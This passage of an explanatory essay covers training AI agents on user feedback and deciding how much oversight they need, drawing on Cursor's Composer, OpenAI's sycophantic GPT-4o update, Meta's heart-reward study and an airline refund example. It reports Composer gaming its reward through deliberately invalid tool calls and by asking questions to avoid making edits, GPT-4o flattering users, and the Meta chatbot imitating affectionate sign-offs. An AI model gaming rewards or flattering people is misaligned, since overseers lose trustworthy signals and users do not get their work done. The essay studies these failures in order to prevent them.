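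By March 2026 Cursor had applied the approach to Composer, a model that does whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Software collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards.
2. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
3. The new version runs through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' real sessions.
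4. If nothing has become significantly worse, the new version goes to users, and the cycle starts again.

Speed matters because the method works best on reactions to the version being trained. With older data, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, the number of users or confidence intervals. The first two measures resemble what the training rewards, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent check would be.

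Training also taught Composer two ways to earn a better score without doing better work, a problem known as reward hacking. One was to write an invalid tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor had been discarding every example that contained an invalid call, so these attempts never counted against the model. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other trick Composer learned was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward did nothing to discourage asking too many. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the drop on a chart and changed the reward. Giving zero reward for making no suggestion had worked in Tab, because a programmer who gets no suggestion just keeps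 typing, but someone who asks Composer for a repair needs the code fixed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking riskier but also easier to catch. In a simulation, reward hacking only shows up as a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work doesn't get done. If the reward captures what users want, they say, raising it must improve the model. The argument depends on the reward meeting that condition and on users noticing the problem. Programmers soon notice when an agent won't edit their code, but the airline's customers are unlikely to complain about refunds that are too large.

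User feedback will also change as tasks get longer. Cursor now usually gets a reaction within an hour of an edit. An agent that works alone for several hours gets fewer reactions, though each is to a complete result. Training in simulation has problems too. Cursor reported unexpected reward hacking on artificial tasks while training the later Composer 2.5.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's checks.

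The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the ratings probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't report a test that isolates the effect of the ratings.

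The tests before launch generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt "slightly off", and several were concerned about its tone. The company decided that users' positive reactions outweighed these impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

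The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the old version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A slower release might not have helped much, because OpenAI had already tried the model on a small group, whose reactions were the misleading evidence. Staged release limits harm only if someone measures the right thing at each stage. OpenAI has since said it will block launches over problems such as deception or unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is testers' judgement. The airline could similarly let an experienced refund clerk delay a release if the agent's replies seem too eager to please.

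### Why a target stops measuring well

A measure is useful because it usually tracks something the operator cares about. Once training rewards the measure, the agent can raise it in ways that have nothing to do with quality. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

Suppose, for example, that the airline trains its agent to have fewer refunds rejected by reviewers. Overrides will fall from 3% to 2% if the share of bad refunds falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. They will also fall to 2% if the agent makes as many mistakes as before but explains them so persuasively that reviewers catch 20% of them instead of 40%. Before the training, nothing was pushing the catch rate down, so a fall in overrides was decent evidence of better refunds. After it, a fall could have either cause, and persuasive wording may be easier to learn than fare rules.

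Meta observed a similar change with its chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when users would add a heart to a reply, which they did for about one reply in a thousand. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't trained to get hearts, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the real changes in how often users added them. The researchers then made the predicted hearts part of the reward, alongside helpfulness and safety.

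Users left 9.7% more hearts in a live test when training gave hearts a small weight, and 28% more when that weight was tripled. But at the higher weight, scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and replies became bubblier. With too much emphasis on hearts, the chatbot also began adding closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users had often left hearts when ending a pleasant conversation and the model had learned to imitate the ending. The model that predicted hearts also tended to give justified refusals low scores, because people seldom respond to those with a heart. A high correlation before training therefore did not guarantee that the measure would remain reliable afterwards.

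The airline should keep some measures out of training altogether:

- **The near-miss rate.** An agent trained on it could learn to make every required lookup and ignore the results.
- **A random sample of finished conversations.** A second reviewer checks these against the booking and payment records.
- **Late outcomes.** These include reversals, card disputes and repeat contacts about the same problem.

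Using a measure to choose between prompts can make it less reliable, even if no model is trained on it. If the airline tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest near misses, it will partly be selecting for luck and for prompts that lower the count without improving the decisions. The random sample stays trustworthy only if the airline uses it to check a choice it has already made.

If the best measures are kept out of training, the training has to rely on poorer ones. It is reasonable to make an exception for exact checks and use them in training. If a program can calculate the correct refund, the agent can score well only by paying that amount, provided that the airline also counts broken tool calls, unnecessary questions and handovers to staff. Cursor's experience suggests watching the share of cases that training leaves out as closely as the average score.

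### Giving the agent more freedom, and taking it back

A better agent may not need as much supervision. Suppose staff review every refund above $500, and the airline is considering raising the limit to $800. A review costs $8 and a wrong refund in this range loses $400 on average. If *b* is the share of bad refunds and *s* the reviewers' catch rate, the average review saves

s × b × $400

If reviewers catch 40% of bad refunds and 5.1% of refunds are bad, each review saves about $8.20 on average, which barely covers its cost. If a repair halves the share of bad refunds, the saving falls to about $4.10, which is less than the review costs.

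The same calculation can be misleading. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, as in Anthropic's experiment, reviews save less than $3 even though the agent makes just as many errors. The airline should improve those reviews before it considers removing them. It should also set a separate limit on the agent's own error rate, such as 1%, and test whether the agent meets it on refunds between $500 and $800. A good record on $100 refunds wouldn't be enough, because expensive tickets often have more complicated rules.

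To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the airline could check 299 refunds and find no errors, but an agent with a true rate of 0.5% would pass that test only 22% of the time. Allowing up to 12 errors in 2,000 refunds gives the same confidence, and the same agent would pass about 79% of the time. The airline needs these checks even if approval rates are high. A program can compare most of the amounts with the fare rules, so people needn't read all 2,000.

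The airline can then raise the limit for a random half of customers and compare losses. It should keep the running total of refunds for each booking. Irreversible actions need a stricter standard, and some may never meet it. An agent that cancels seats on full flights correctly 99.9% of the time could still strand a family every few months.

Taking freedom back should require much less evidence. Restoring review for 100 refunds costs $800, and the airline can reverse the decision next week. It could agree in advance to restore review after any of these events:

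- The agent causes one serious harm that the airline can't undo.
- Near misses or wrong refunds cross the limit on a control chart.
- The airline changes the model, a tool or the fare rules, so that the old evidence no longer describes the current agent.
- Traces go missing, or the nightly check of payments stops running.
- Customers discover a claim that the agent accepts too easily.

Each event should affect only the permissions it concerns. Suppose the fare system fails and an engineer lets the cancellation tool accept requests without a code until the system recovers. The agent could again cancel based only on what a customer says, so staff should handle cancellations until the tool requires codes again. The agent can keep changing seats in the meantime.
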